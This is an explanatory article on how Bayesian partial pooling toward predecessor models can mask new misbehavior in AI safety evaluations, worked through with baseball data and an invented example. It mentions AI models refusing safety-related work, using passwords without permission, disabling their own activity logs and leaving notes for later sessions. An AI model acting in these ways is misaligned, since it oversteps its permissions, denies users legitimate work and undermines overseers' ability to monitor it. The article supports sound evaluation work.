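# Shrinkage toward predecessor models and the masking of new AI behavior

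## Why judge a new AI model partly by its predecessors?

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff and sometimes outside testers try to estimate how the model will behave once many people use it. They draw on tests of the model itself and on evidence from its predecessors, the developer's earlier models. The standard statistical method for combining the two is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for the new model toward the average for its predecessors, an effect called shrinkage. Shrinkage makes most estimates more accurate, but it can also hide a model that behaves differently from its predecessors, which is the kind safety evaluators most want to catch.

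There is much less evidence about a new model than about its predecessors. A new model may come with a few hundred relevant test runs (a run is one complete, observed attempt at a task), while its predecessors have thousands of runs and months of public use. Cost is one reason. A single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars of computing, according to *HiBayES*, a 2025 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, who wrote the paper, expect evaluations with fewer than 20 data points to become more common.

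Having few test runs is a bigger problem when the behavior is rare. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 74 percent chance that 300 runs will include no instance of it. An evaluator who looked only at those runs would then report a rate of zero, even though the model might do the harmful thing many times a day in wide use. The predecessors' record gives some idea of the likely rate.

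That rate is a propensity, meaning how often a model performs a given behavior when it has the opportunity. It differs from a capability, since a model may be able to delete a company's backups but almost never do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a paper on measuring propensities, reports that estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks not used to make them. This is some reason to treat a propensity as a lasting property of a model rather than an accident of one test. Using one model's propensity to predict the next model's requires a further assumption.

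Nobody observes a propensity directly, so Bayesian statistics spreads probability over all the values it might have. The *prior* is that spread before the new test results come in, and here the analyst builds it from the predecessors. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed results under each possible value of the propensity. The analyst multiplies the two, value by value, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The outcome is the *posterior*, the spread of probability after the tests:

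posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

A broad prior gives way to a small amount of data. A sharply peaked one needs a great deal.

### No pooling, complete pooling, partial pooling

Bob Carpenter's tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes three ways to estimate a group of related rates. With no pooling, the analyst estimates each AI model's propensity from its own runs alone. With complete pooling, the analyst assumes that all the models share one propensity and combines their runs. With partial pooling, which lies between these, the analyst assumes that each model has its own propensity, drawn from a shared population, and also estimates that population's mean (the family mean) and standard deviation (the between-model spread, τ). Carpenter notes that partial pooling becomes complete pooling when τ is zero and no pooling when τ is infinite. So the more the earlier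 models in a family have differed, the less their record should influence the estimate for a new one.

Carpenter uses baseball data that Efron and Morris published in 1975. The data cover the hits of 18 major-league players in their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, with the rest of the season as a check. The group's early batting average was .265. A later version of the tutorial, for Stan's companion package rstanarm, gives these estimates for the two players who started best and the two who started worst.

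| Player | First 45 at-bats | Partial pooling | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .283 | .346 |
| Robinson | .378 | .281 | .298 |
| Munson | .178 | .253 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .250 | .200 |

For 14 of the 18 players, the pooled estimate was closer to the later average than the raw one was. Robinson's hot start was mostly luck, and so was Munson's bad one. The four exceptions include Clemente and Alvis, the players at the top and bottom of the list. Clemente was an exceptional hitter, but partial pooling treated most of his early record as chance. The margins for both players are small, and two players prove little, but they illustrate how pooling can understate real differences at the extremes.

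Theory also supports judging a new model partly by its predecessors. Andrew Gelman recalls, in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), that Stein and James proved around 1960 that shrinkage lowers the mean squared error compared with unpooled estimates, even for unrelated quantities. That result applies to the group's combined error and doesn't guarantee a better estimate for any single member, so a low average error across a model family offers little reassurance to an evaluator who has to approve or hold back one particular model.

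The simplest form of partial pooling assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing any data, the analyst has no reason to expect one model to differ from the others in a particular direction. The models may still differ widely.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for AI models, because they arrive in order and each is usually more capable than the last. The lecture slides of Berestycki and Sejdinovic (2019) present the assumption as natural when the experiments have no order. Gelman responds to such worries that an analyst can put known differences into the statistical model, either as an extra predictor or by fitting a mixture of several populations. A reader objected under his post that this works only for structure the analyst already knows about, and that anyone who starts from exchangeability has agreed in advance to ignore the order of the results, whatever it turns out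 to be. Both points seem right, since a developer can add a predictor for a known change in its training method but not for a change that nobody has noticed. The reader did accept that an analyst could keep checking the statistical model against the data and drop it when they conflict.

### What evaluators of AI pool at present

HiBayES, a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, applies partial pooling to AI test results. It uses hierarchical models, in which estimates for questions are nested within benchmarks, benchmarks within domains such as coding, and domains within AI models. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it on three cases.

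In the first case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The framework estimated its success rate at 0.47 in coding and 0.84 in reasoning, and put its overall performance halfway between them. A plain average over all the answers would be about 0.78, only because there were five times as many reasoning questions. The second case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Here the paper uses the term "shrinkage" to describe how estimates for a subdomain contract toward those of the domain above it. The third case tests four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents (systems that use tools to do multi-step work), with only ten repeats per task.

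HiBayES pools over tasks and over the AI models in the same comparison, but not over generations, since none of the fitted statistical models has a level that groups one developer's successive releases. Luettgau and colleagues describe relatives of the tested model as a reasonable source for a prior. For future work, they suggest predicting an untested model's capabilities from those of another model in the same family. All three demonstrations measure capability, in the form of correct answers, and none measures how often a model misbehaves.

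Other recent work uses similar pooling. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial comparing people who used a language model with people who used the internet, fitted its five tasks both separately and with partial pooling, and chose a pooled model because it predicted left-out data better. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools over the subdomains of a single system. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) is closer to the problem here because its Bayesian method allows an analyst to reuse prior evidence "when justified". The difficulty with predecessor models is deciding when that reuse is justified.

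*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, finds hierarchical models the steadiest of four methods when data are scarce, but calls them "largely absent from AI evaluation practice". Evaluators who argue from earlier models in words, as developers' risk reports do, are also pooling, but without stating how much weight the earlier models get. Evaluators who use hierarchical models may be tempted to test new models less. UK AISI's web summary, *HiBayES*, lists smaller test sets among the method's benefits. Smaller test sets do reduce costs, but the fewer runs a new model gets, the more its estimate depends on everything else in the pool.

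### A running example

In this invented example, a developer tests whether its models will take one serious unauthorized action, using a password without the user's permission. The predecessors did this in about 1 of 1,000 test runs. The new model does it in 3 of 100 runs, so its observed rate is 3 percent, about thirty times the predecessors' rate.

The likelihood of this result is much lower if nothing has changed. The chance of seeing exactly 3 such actions in 100 runs would be about 23 percent if the new model's true propensity were 3 percent, but only about 1 in 6,800 if it were 0.1 percent, like the family's.

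The analyst summarizes the predecessors' record as a Beta(10, 9990) prior. A Beta distribution is a curve over all rates from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, fix its shape. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), here 10/10,000, or 1 in 1,000. Statisticians like it for rates because updating takes only addition. After *s* occurrences in *n* runs, the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes the posterior

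Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*).

Each occurrence adds one to the first number and each uneventful run adds one to the second. It follows that the prior's own two numbers act like runs that the analyst has already seen: 10 with the unauthorized action and 9,990 without. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a review from medicine, where the habit of borrowing from earlier studies is much older, calls the sum *a* + *b* the prior's effective sample size. In this case it is 10,000. (Carpenter's tutorial subtracts one from each number, because it counts from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), in which every rate is equally probable. That would make 9,998, and the difference has no importance here.)

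An analyst can see what the prior contributes by ignoring the predecessors and starting from the flat prior instead, which gives Beta(4, 98). Its mean is 3.9 percent, and 95 percent of its probability lies between roughly 1.1 and 8.4 percent. That range is wide, as expected from 100 runs, but all of it lies far above the family's rate.

By contrast, the Beta(10, 9990) prior has a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points, according to the variance formula in *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, and 95 percent of its probability lies between about 0.05 and 0.17 percent. A rate of 3 percent is about ninety standard deviations above its mean. This prior is extremely strong by the standard of Luettgau and colleagues, who recommend only mildly informative priors so that data can still outweigh them.

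The prior's strength depends only partly on the number of earlier runs. The prior describes where the propensity of a new member of the family is likely to fall, so its width has to reflect how much the members really differ. Beta(10, 9990) implies that τ is about 0.03 percentage points. If the predecessors' true rates had varied by 0.1 percentage points instead, the matching prior would be close to Beta(1, 999). It would have the same mean but count for only 1,000 runs, even if the developer had tested its old models a million times. An analyst who sets the prior's strength by adding up the old runs is therefore using complete pooling, because this assumes that each old run is as informative about the new model as one of the new model's own. The example takes the close agreement among the predecessors as given. The estimate for the new model must then fall between 0.1 and 3 percent, and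 the shrinkage formula determines where.

### A changed rate and a new kind of behavior

All of this concerns a behavior that the testers already knew about and counted. If the new model does it more often than its predecessors did, a strong prior will lead the analyst to understate the change. But the analyst can still estimate the mean and spread of the behavior's rate across the model family, and anyone who doubts the prior can try another and see how the result changes.

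A new model may also do something that nobody measured in its predecessors. Suppose that in one run it leaves instructions for itself in a file where a later session will find them, and that nobody who tested the earlier models looked for such files. The family has no rate for this behavior, so there is nothing to pool. An analyst can count 10,000 earlier runs without a report as zero occurrences, and so as evidence of a low rate, only if the testers would have noticed the behavior and written it down. Otherwise, the missing reports carry no information about the predecessors or the new model.

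What evaluators can learn from earlier models depends on which behaviors the testers counted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with safety-related work. An evaluator of the next model who had only the sabotage results would have no refusal rate to compare it with.

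Whether testers see a new kind of behavior or a changed rate of an old one depends partly on how broadly they draw their categories. If "unauthorized action" covers everything a model does without permission, they will count almost any new behavior as another instance of an old one and treat it as a change in rate. In the running example, the 3 actions in 100 runs could be the predecessors' familiar misuse of a password, thirty times as frequent. They could also include a different kind of action, such as using the password to switch off the log of the model's own activity. The count is 3 either way, so someone has to read the transcripts to tell which happened.

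## How far does partial pooling pull an unusual new model toward the family mean?

In the running example, partial pooling estimates the new model's propensity at about 0.13 percent, although its own test runs show 3 percent. A short formula gives the size of that pull, and it is easiest to derive when the measurement errors are normally distributed.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose tests of a new model give an observed value *x* for some propensity, with standard error *s*. (The standard error is the typical distance between an observed value and the true one. In this section *s* no longer stands for a count of occurrences.) Across the family, the true propensities follow a normal distribution with mean *M* and standard deviation τ, the between-model spread. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives another normal distribution. Its mean is an average of *x* and *M*, in which each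 counts in proportion to its precision, meaning one divided by its variance:

posterior mean = (*x*/*s*² + *M*/τ²) / (1/*s*² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by *s*²τ² turns this into

posterior mean = (τ²*x* + *s*²*M*) / (*s*² + τ²).

Now let *B* = *s*²/(*s*² + τ²). The weight on *M* is then *B*, the weight on *x* is 1 − *B*, and the formula becomes

posterior mean = *x* + *B*(*M* − *x*).

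*B* is the fraction of the way the estimate moves toward the family mean. The estimate moves halfway if the test noise equals the between-model spread, and 90 percent of the way if the noise is three times the spread.

The formula for *B* does not include the observed value *x*, so a model one point above the family mean and a model ten points above it both move toward the mean by the same fraction. With *B* at 90 percent, the first moves 0.9 points and the second moves 9. The correction grows with the model's distance from the family mean, without any upper limit. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, call the procedure "myopic" for this reason. They add that a larger τ doesn't solve the problem, since it weakens the pull on ordinary and exceptional cases in equal proportion.

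The posterior variance is *B*τ², which doesn't depend on *x* either. An analyst who uses this formula is therefore exactly as confident after a result that contradicts the family's record as after one that matches it.

### The pooled estimate in the running example

The normal formula is rough for rates near zero, where the standard error depends heavily on the rate itself. The Beta prior has an exact counterpart. Its posterior mean is a weighted average of the family mean, with weight *a* + *b*, and the observed rate, with weight *n*. The fraction *B* is then (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). With a family record worth 10,000 runs and 100 runs of the new model, *B* is 10,000/10,100, or 99 percent, and the estimate is

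(10 + 3)/(10,000 + 100) = 13/10,100 ≈ 0.13 percent.

The new model's raw rate is thirty times the family's, but its pooled estimate is only about 1.3 times the family's. About 95 percent of the posterior probability lies between 0.07 and 0.21 percent, so an analyst who trusted the posterior would consider even a true rate of 1 percent practically impossible.

Even if the new model had taken the unauthorized action in all 100 runs, the pooled estimate would rise only to 110/10,100, or 1.1 percent.

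The pull depends mostly on how many runs' worth of weight the analyst gives the family record. The next table keeps the family mean at 1 in 1,000 and reduces only that weight.

| Weight of family record | Implied τ (percentage points) | Fraction *B* | Pooled estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 0.03 | 99% | 0.13% | 0.07–0.21% |
| 1,000 runs | 0.10 | 91% | 0.36% | 0.10–0.80% |
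| 100 runs | 0.31 | 50% | 1.55% | 0.33–3.7% |

Suppose the developer holds back any model with an estimated rate above 1 percent. With the same test results, the new model passes at the first two weights and fails at the third. The weight varies with the inverse square of τ, so whether the estimate is 0.13 or 1.55 percent depends entirely on whether the predecessors' true rates typically vary by 0.03 or 0.3 percentage points, and few developers could say which is right.

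The Beta(0.1, 99.9) prior in the bottom row also implies an odd family, in which most models almost never take the action and a few take it fairly often. That may describe rare misbehavior better than a tight cluster around 1 in 1,000 does, but an analyst can't determine which shape to use from the mean and τ alone.

Few runs of the new model have the same effect as a heavy family record, because only the ratio of the two matters. If the new model had taken the action in 30 of 1,000 runs, the pooled estimate at full weight would be 40/11,000, or 0.36 percent, as in the middle row. With 20 runs, *B* would be 99.8 percent.

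### Stein's paradox and the Clemente problem

Whether a pull this strong is a mistake depends on how often an unusual result reflects a real difference. The baseball data help answer that. For *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) wanted players with 30 to 50 at-bats, enough for a normal approximation but few enough to leave most of the season to predict. They included Clemente because they expected an extreme case to be harder for the method. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on April 26 or May 3, 1970.

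Over 45 at-bats, a .265 hitter's average has a standard error of about .066. The variance of the 18 early averages was .0049, and chance alone would account for .0043 of it. Most of what separated the leaders from the stragglers was therefore probably luck. The method estimates *B* from the data themselves. In the version with plain averages, which Kurz (2019), in *Stein's Paradox and What Partial Pooling Can Do For You*, works through by hand, the formula is

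*B* = (*k* − 3)*s*² / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²,

where *k* is the number of players, *x̄* is their average and the sum runs over all of them. Here *B* is 15 × .00433/.0824, or about .79. Don Kessinger, who had started at .289, drops by .019 to .270. Clemente, who had started at .400, drops by .106 to .294. Efron and Morris first transformed the averages so that the noise would be about equal for every player, and their prediction for Clemente was .290. He hit .346 over the rest of the season.

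The method cut the group's total squared error on the transformed scale from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5. James and Stein's theorem guarantees that shrinking at least four normal measurements with the same known error toward their own mean in this way reduces the total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. Statisticians call this Stein's paradox because the players bat independently, yet Clemente's hits raise the estimate for Thurman Munson, near the bottom of the list, by raising the group's average.

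Noise spreads measurements out. The true values have a variance of τ², while the observed values have a variance of about *s*² + τ², so the highest observed values tend to be too high and the lowest too low. Pulling them all toward the mean removes some of this extra spread.

For a single member of the group, however, Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error can be up to *k*/4 times that of the raw value. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, called this the "Clemente problem". In his view, the estimate for Clemente relied too much on the results of less talented players.

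Clemente's actual season is weak evidence for the Clemente problem. His raw average missed by .054, and the shrunken estimate of .290 missed by .056. Shrinking plain averages instead gave .294, which missed by .052, slightly less than the raw average did. Simulation gives a clearer answer because it can repeat the start of the season many times. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* took each player's later average as his true ability and simulated 1,000 new starts of 90 at-bats each. All 1,000 shrunken estimates for Clemente fell below his later average of .346. Their typical error was .077, compared with .049 for his raw averages. Shrinkage did better for 14 of the 18 players and worse for the two best and the two worst hitters.

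*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the same problem outside baseball, in a simulation of ten quantities, nine with true values between about −0.8 and 1.9 and one with a true value of 4. Shrinkage reduced the average squared error for each of the nine and lowered the total across all ten from 10.12 to 8.13, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

### The case for shrinkage

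Most players who hit unusually well or badly in their first 45 at-bats did not keep hitting that way. Frank Howard hit .356 in those at-bats and .276 afterwards, and Jay Johnstone fell from .333 to .222. Munson started poorly but was the second-best hitter of the 18 over the rest of the season.

The table of errors in Pericchi and Pérez is stronger evidence for this. Predicting the group average for every player gave a mean squared error about a third of that from the players' raw averages. Shrinkage reduced it by roughly another tenth. There was also outside evidence against taking .400 at face value. According to Carpenter's Stan tutorial, the last player to hit .400 over a whole season, Ted Williams, had done so about 30 years earlier.

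Evaluators of AI models face the same risk of false alarms. If a model's true rate for some behavior is 1 in 1,000, 100 runs still have an almost 10 percent chance of including at least one instance, which would make the observed rate at least ten times the true rate. A developer who tests a new model for 50 behaviors, with 100 runs for each and all still at the family's old rate of 1 in 1,000, should expect about five such results. Treating each one as a change in the model would waste a lot of work, and staff might learn to ignore the alarms. Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, describes relying only on direct evidence as impractical in large-scale analyses.

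This defense of shrinkage is persuasive for a model with 1 unauthorized action in 100 runs, but much less so for a model with 3. If 50 behaviors each occurred at the family's rate, there would be less than a 1 percent chance of seeing any of them 3 or more times in 100 runs. An analyst would want to discount the first result heavily and the second much less, but the formula moves both 99 percent of the way to the family mean, to 0.11 percent and 0.13 percent respectively.

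### Limited translation estimators

Efron and Morris noted in an earlier article that the usual Bayes estimate carries a high risk when the true value lies far from the prior mean. They proposed a compromise called a limited translation estimator. The analyst calculates the usual shrunken estimate but doesn't let it move more than a set number of standard errors from the observed value. Ordinary cases usually stay within this limit and shrink in full, while an extreme case moves only as far as the limit allows.

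Efron and Morris (1975) tried a loose limit and a tight one on the baseball data. The tight limit let an estimate move by at most 0.68 standard errors. These are the results for the two players at each end of the list.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Full shrinkage | Loose limit | Tight limit | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .334 | .351 | .346 |
| Robinson | .378 | .286 | .313 | .329 | .298 |
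| Munson | .178 | .244 | .233 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .208 | .194 | .200 |

Both limits bring the estimates for Clemente and Alvis, the real exceptions, much closer to the truth, but they worsen the estimate for Munson, which already had the largest error in the group. A limit on the pull treats a real exception and a run of bad luck of the same size alike, so any protection for the real exception makes the estimate for the unlucky case less accurate.

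Limiting the shrinkage did little harm to overall accuracy here. The loose limit was 3.9 times as accurate as the raw averages, compared with 3.5 times for full shrinkage and 3.0 times for the tight limit. In theory, the tight limit keeps 80 percent of shrinkage's reduction in overall expected error, and it lowers the worst expected error for any single player from 4.6 times that of the raw average to 1.5 times.

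In the running example, the observed rate of 3 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. A limit of one standard error would keep the estimate at or above about 1.3 percent, which is ten times the pooled figure and above the developer's 1 percent threshold. With a single unauthorized action in 100 runs, the standard error would be almost as large as the observed rate, and the same limit would leave the pooled estimate of 0.11 percent unchanged. This is close to what a careful analyst would want, but the limit is still a rule of thumb, especially for rates so close to zero, and the theory does not determine where to set it. Pericchi and Pérez call the approach clever but ad hoc, and they obtain similar behavior from priors with heavier tails.

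An analyst can sometimes shrink toward a better target than the family mean. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* points out that any baseball fan would have known that Clemente had led the league over several previous seasons and did not belong in a pool with 17 ordinary hitters. A new AI model has no such track record. But if a behavior has become more common as models have become more capable, the analyst can fit a line through the predecessors and shrink the new model's estimate toward the line's prediction. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the formula, which replaces *k* − 3 with *k* − 4 because the analyst must also estimate a slope. The formula produces no shrinkage with fewer than five models, and some families contain only about that many.

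### Estimating the spread from a few predecessors

All of these calculations need a value for τ, and a developer may have only four or five predecessors from which to estimate it. Even if an analyst knew the true propensities of five predecessors exactly, and they came from a normal distribution, their standard deviation would fall below the true τ about 59 percent of the time. A 95 percent interval for τ would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times that standard deviation. With four predecessors, the upper end would be 3.7 times.

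If the running example's τ of 0.03 percentage points came from five predecessors, the true value could plausibly be 0.09. At that value, the family record would count as much as about 1,200 runs instead of 10,000, and the pooled estimate for the new model would rise from 0.13 to 0.32 percent. Sampling error in τ explains part of the masking, although τ would have to be larger still to bring the estimate near 3 percent.

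Even with 18 cases, it is quite uncertain how far to pull an unusual one toward the average. Kurz fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to the baseball data and estimated the spread between players at 0.16 on the log-odds scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.42. By a rough conversion, a spread at the low end would move Clemente's estimate almost all the way to the group average of .265, while one at the high end would move it only about 40 percent of the way, to .347, which is almost exactly what he went on to hit.

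Nobody knows the predecessors' propensities exactly, and for rare behaviors this can make τ appear to be zero. Five predecessors with 300 runs each and true rates around 1 in 1,000 will mostly show zero or one occurrence, whether or not their true rates differ. If the observed differences are no larger than chance would produce, the estimate of *B* can come out above 1. Efron and Morris recommend capping it at 1 in that case, which is sensible for accuracy across the group. But at the cap, every model's estimate is the family mean, and the new model's own test results affect its estimate only by shifting that mean.

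Besides sampling error, the developer's choice of which models to release can make the estimate of τ too small. The family record usually covers only released models. If the developer retrained or abandoned an earlier candidate after it misbehaved in testing, that candidate's rate may be missing. The released models will then vary less than the models that the developer's training methods produce, and a new model still in testing belongs to the more varied group.

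A fully Bayesian analysis gives τ its own prior instead of fixing it at one value, and that prior can favor small values even when the analyst means it to be neutral. Pericchi and Pérez tried a common choice, an inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters set to 0.01, on the baseball data. Its density for the between-player variance peaks near 0.01, in units where the noise variance is 1, while the Efron and Morris estimate was about 0.26. With this prior, the prediction for Clemente fell from .290 to .282, further from the truth, though some of the difference may come from averaging over τ rather than from the prior's shape. Carpenter's Stan tutorial instead uses a prior on the total *a* + *b* that strongly favors small totals, and therefore weak pooling. Before any data, it gives a total above 10,000 a probability of one in a million. An analyst who started with that prior would need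 very consistent predecessors to arrive at the one in the running example.

Analysts can at least report this uncertainty. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a correction that adds 2/(*N* − 2) times the square of the pull to the posterior variance, where *N* is the number of other cases. Unlike the basic formula, the correction gives an unusual case a wider range than an ordinary one. It assumes that all the cases are equally well measured. With four predecessors, the correction alone contributes a standard deviation as large as the pull, so even an estimate pulled far toward the family mean would have a range wide enough to include the observed value.

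### When the analyst includes the new model in the fit

So far the family's mean and spread have come from the predecessors alone. In the baseball analysis, the mean and spread came from all 18 players, including Clemente. According to the same chapter, including a case in its own comparison group improves accuracy. It also means that an outlier somewhat affects how far every member of the group is pulled.

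*Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) tested this by giving Clemente two extra hits in his first 45 at-bats, which raised his early average to .444. The James–Stein method then shrank all the players' averages less, including those of the other 17, whose records had not changed. With the plain-average formula above, the two extra hits lower *B* from 79 to 68 percent.

With only a few models, the effect is much larger. Suppose the developer in the running example has five predecessors, all close to 0.1 percent, and adds the new model's 3 percent as a sixth value of equal weight. The family mean rises from 0.1 to 0.58 percent, and the standard deviation of the six rates is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with the earlier τ of 0.03. Some of that spread is test noise, and a fit that gave the well-tested predecessors more weight would move the mean less. The new model's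 estimate now shrinks much less, so the masking is weaker.

If the developer then judges the next model against this wider spread, a rate that would have been an extreme outlier becomes fairly ordinary. If that model also takes unauthorized actions in 3 percent of its runs, it would be about two standard deviations above the family mean, whereas under the earlier record it would have been about ninety above.

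## Can heavy-tailed priors let an exceptional model stand out?

A heavy-tailed prior can let an exceptional model stand out if the model's test results are clearly out of line with the family's record. Such a prior gives values far from its center much more probability than a normal distribution does. In the running example, making the tails heavier while leaving the middle of the prior almost unchanged raises the new model's estimated rate of unauthorized actions from 0.13 percent to about 2.2 percent. If the model had taken 1 unauthorized action in 100 runs instead of 3, the estimate would stay near 0.2 percent.

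### How the tail sets the pull

Suppose again that the test result *x* has normal errors with standard error *s*. Averaging the likelihood over the prior π(μ) gives the marginal density *m*(*x*), which measures how probable the analyst considered the result *x* before the test:

*m*(*x*) = ∫ N(*x* | μ, *s*²) π(μ) dμ

Differentiating with respect to *x* puts a factor of (μ − *x*)/*s*² inside the integral. Dividing by *m*(*x*) then turns the integral into an average over the posterior, so the slope of log *m* at *x* equals (posterior mean − *x*)/*s*². Rearranged, this is

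posterior mean = *x* + *s*² × (slope of log *m* at *x*).

Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula. The pull on an estimate depends only on how steeply log *m* falls at the observed value. If the prior has heavier tails than the errors, *m* falls almost exactly as the prior does far from the family mean. The pull on an unusual model's estimate therefore depends on the steepness of the prior's tail.

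The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, which gets steeper in proportion to the distance from the center, so the pull toward the center grows at the same rate. The double exponential density is two exponential curves placed back to back, so its logarithm is a straight line on each side and the pull levels off. A Cauchy density falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance *d*, so the slope of its logarithm is about −2/*d* and the pull approaches zero as *d* grows.

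A Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, so an analyst can't compare the three priors by giving them the same τ. Pericchi and Pérez match the priors' quartiles instead, so the middle half of each prior's probability covers the same range. The pulls below use that matching, with *s* and the normal prior's τ both equal to 1.

| Distance of result from family mean | Pull, normal | Pull, double exponential | Pull, Cauchy |
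|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

For a model six units above the family mean, the estimates are 3.0 with the normal prior, 4.97 with the double exponential and 5.64 with the Cauchy. The double exponential behaves much like a limited translation estimator, since it never moves an estimate by more than about one unit. The Cauchy prior pulls hardest a little more than two units from the mean and less strongly farther out. Close to the mean, both heavy-tailed priors pull at least as hard as the normal one, so ordinary models still benefit from shrinkage.

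The prior's tail also affects how certain the analyst is after the test. A normal prior produces the same posterior variance however surprising the result. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2016) uses a 1973 theorem by Philip Dawid to show that under a suitably heavy-tailed prior, the posterior for an extreme result approaches a normal distribution centered on that result, with the test's standard error. The analyst ends up with nearly the same estimate and range as if they had ignored the predecessors.

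### Which source of information gives way

Dawid's theorem is part of the research on conflict resolution, which studies how Bayesian methods behave when two sources of information point to very different values. A prior-data conflict occurs when the data would be very surprising if the prior were right. In normal models, the resulting estimate is a compromise between the prior and the data. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, object that this compromise can contradict both sources. The pooled estimate of 0.13 percent comes close to this, because although it fits the family's record, it makes the new model's results very improbable.

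Dennis Lindley used an approximate calculation in 1968 to show that a Student-t prior keeps the estimate near an extreme observation. Five years later, Dawid gave general conditions for this, which in practice require the prior to be almost flat across the width of the likelihood far from the prior's center. The Cauchy density meets this requirement, but the double exponential does not, because it falls by the same proportion over every unit of distance and so always has some influence on the estimate.

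Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian robustness modelling of scale and location parameters using regularly varying distributions*, credit Dawid and O'Hagan's 1979 paper with conditions under which a conflict between the prior and the data leads to rejecting one or the other. Broadly, the source with the heavier tail is rejected. So a heavy-tailed prior protects the new model's results from shrinkage toward its predecessors only if the analyst describes the test errors with a lighter-tailed distribution.

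Swapping the two distributions in the earlier calculation reverses the answer. With a normal prior and Cauchy errors, a result six units above the family mean produces an estimate only 0.36 units above it, so the analyst almost entirely discounts the new model's data. If both distributions are Cauchy, the posterior has one peak near the family mean and another near the result. The posterior mean is 3.0 units above the family mean, halfway between the peaks, where there is little probability.

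An analyst might have good reason to use heavy-tailed errors, because a broken test environment or a faulty automatic grader can produce extreme results unrelated to the model's behavior. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) illustrates the benefit with 20 data points scattered around a line. As the last point moves further away, a regression with normal errors follows it, while one with Student-t errors returns to the trend in the other 19. This helps if the last point is a recording error. But in a safety evaluation, the odd result may be the model's real behavior, and the same method would then discount it as if it were a fault in the test. Someone has to check whether the 3 unauthorized actions came from working tests, because otherwise the choice of error distribution decides this without evidence.

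In *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, Gagnon (2023) assumes that the data can be trusted and asks which priors lose all influence when they conflict with the data. He compares the Student-t with a distribution that matches the normal in its central 95 percent but has much heavier tails, called log-Pareto tails. When centered in the wrong place, the log-Pareto-tailed prior loses all influence in the limit. The Student-t prior keeps some influence because it still affects the estimate of the noise level, but this influence is small when there are plenty of data.

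Neither prior is reliable if its center is wrong and its scale is far too small. A Student-t prior's tails are heavy only relative to its scale, so as the scale shrinks toward zero, even this prior concentrates all its probability at one point. This matters for AI model families because a few similar predecessors can easily make τ look much smaller than it is.

The theory also does not cover all the statistical models that analysts use. O'Hagan and Pericchi warned in 2012 that the proofs did not begin to cover models as complex as those common in practice. In his later paper, Gagnon lists extensions since then to linear regression and generalized linear models, which include logistic regression for rates. The proofs describe what happens as a conflict becomes infinitely large, so analysts still have to calculate the result when the conflict is moderate.

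### A heavy-tailed prior in the running example

The running example can use a Cauchy prior on the logarithm of the propensity, centered on the family's rate of 1 in 1,000 and cut off at a propensity of 100 percent. Its middle half runs from 0.08 to 0.125 percent, which is about as wide as the middle half of the Beta(10, 9990) prior. These are the estimates for different results in 100 runs.

| Unauthorized actions in 100 runs | Estimate with Beta prior | Estimate with Cauchy prior |
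|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.2% |

Unlike the Beta prior, the Cauchy prior treats 1 and 3 unauthorized actions very differently. It heavily discounts a single action, which is sensible because chance could easily produce one. With 3, most of the posterior moves away from the family's record, and the model no longer meets the developer's 1 percent threshold. About 6 percent of the probability remains below 0.2 percent, which allows for the possibility that the result was a fluke.

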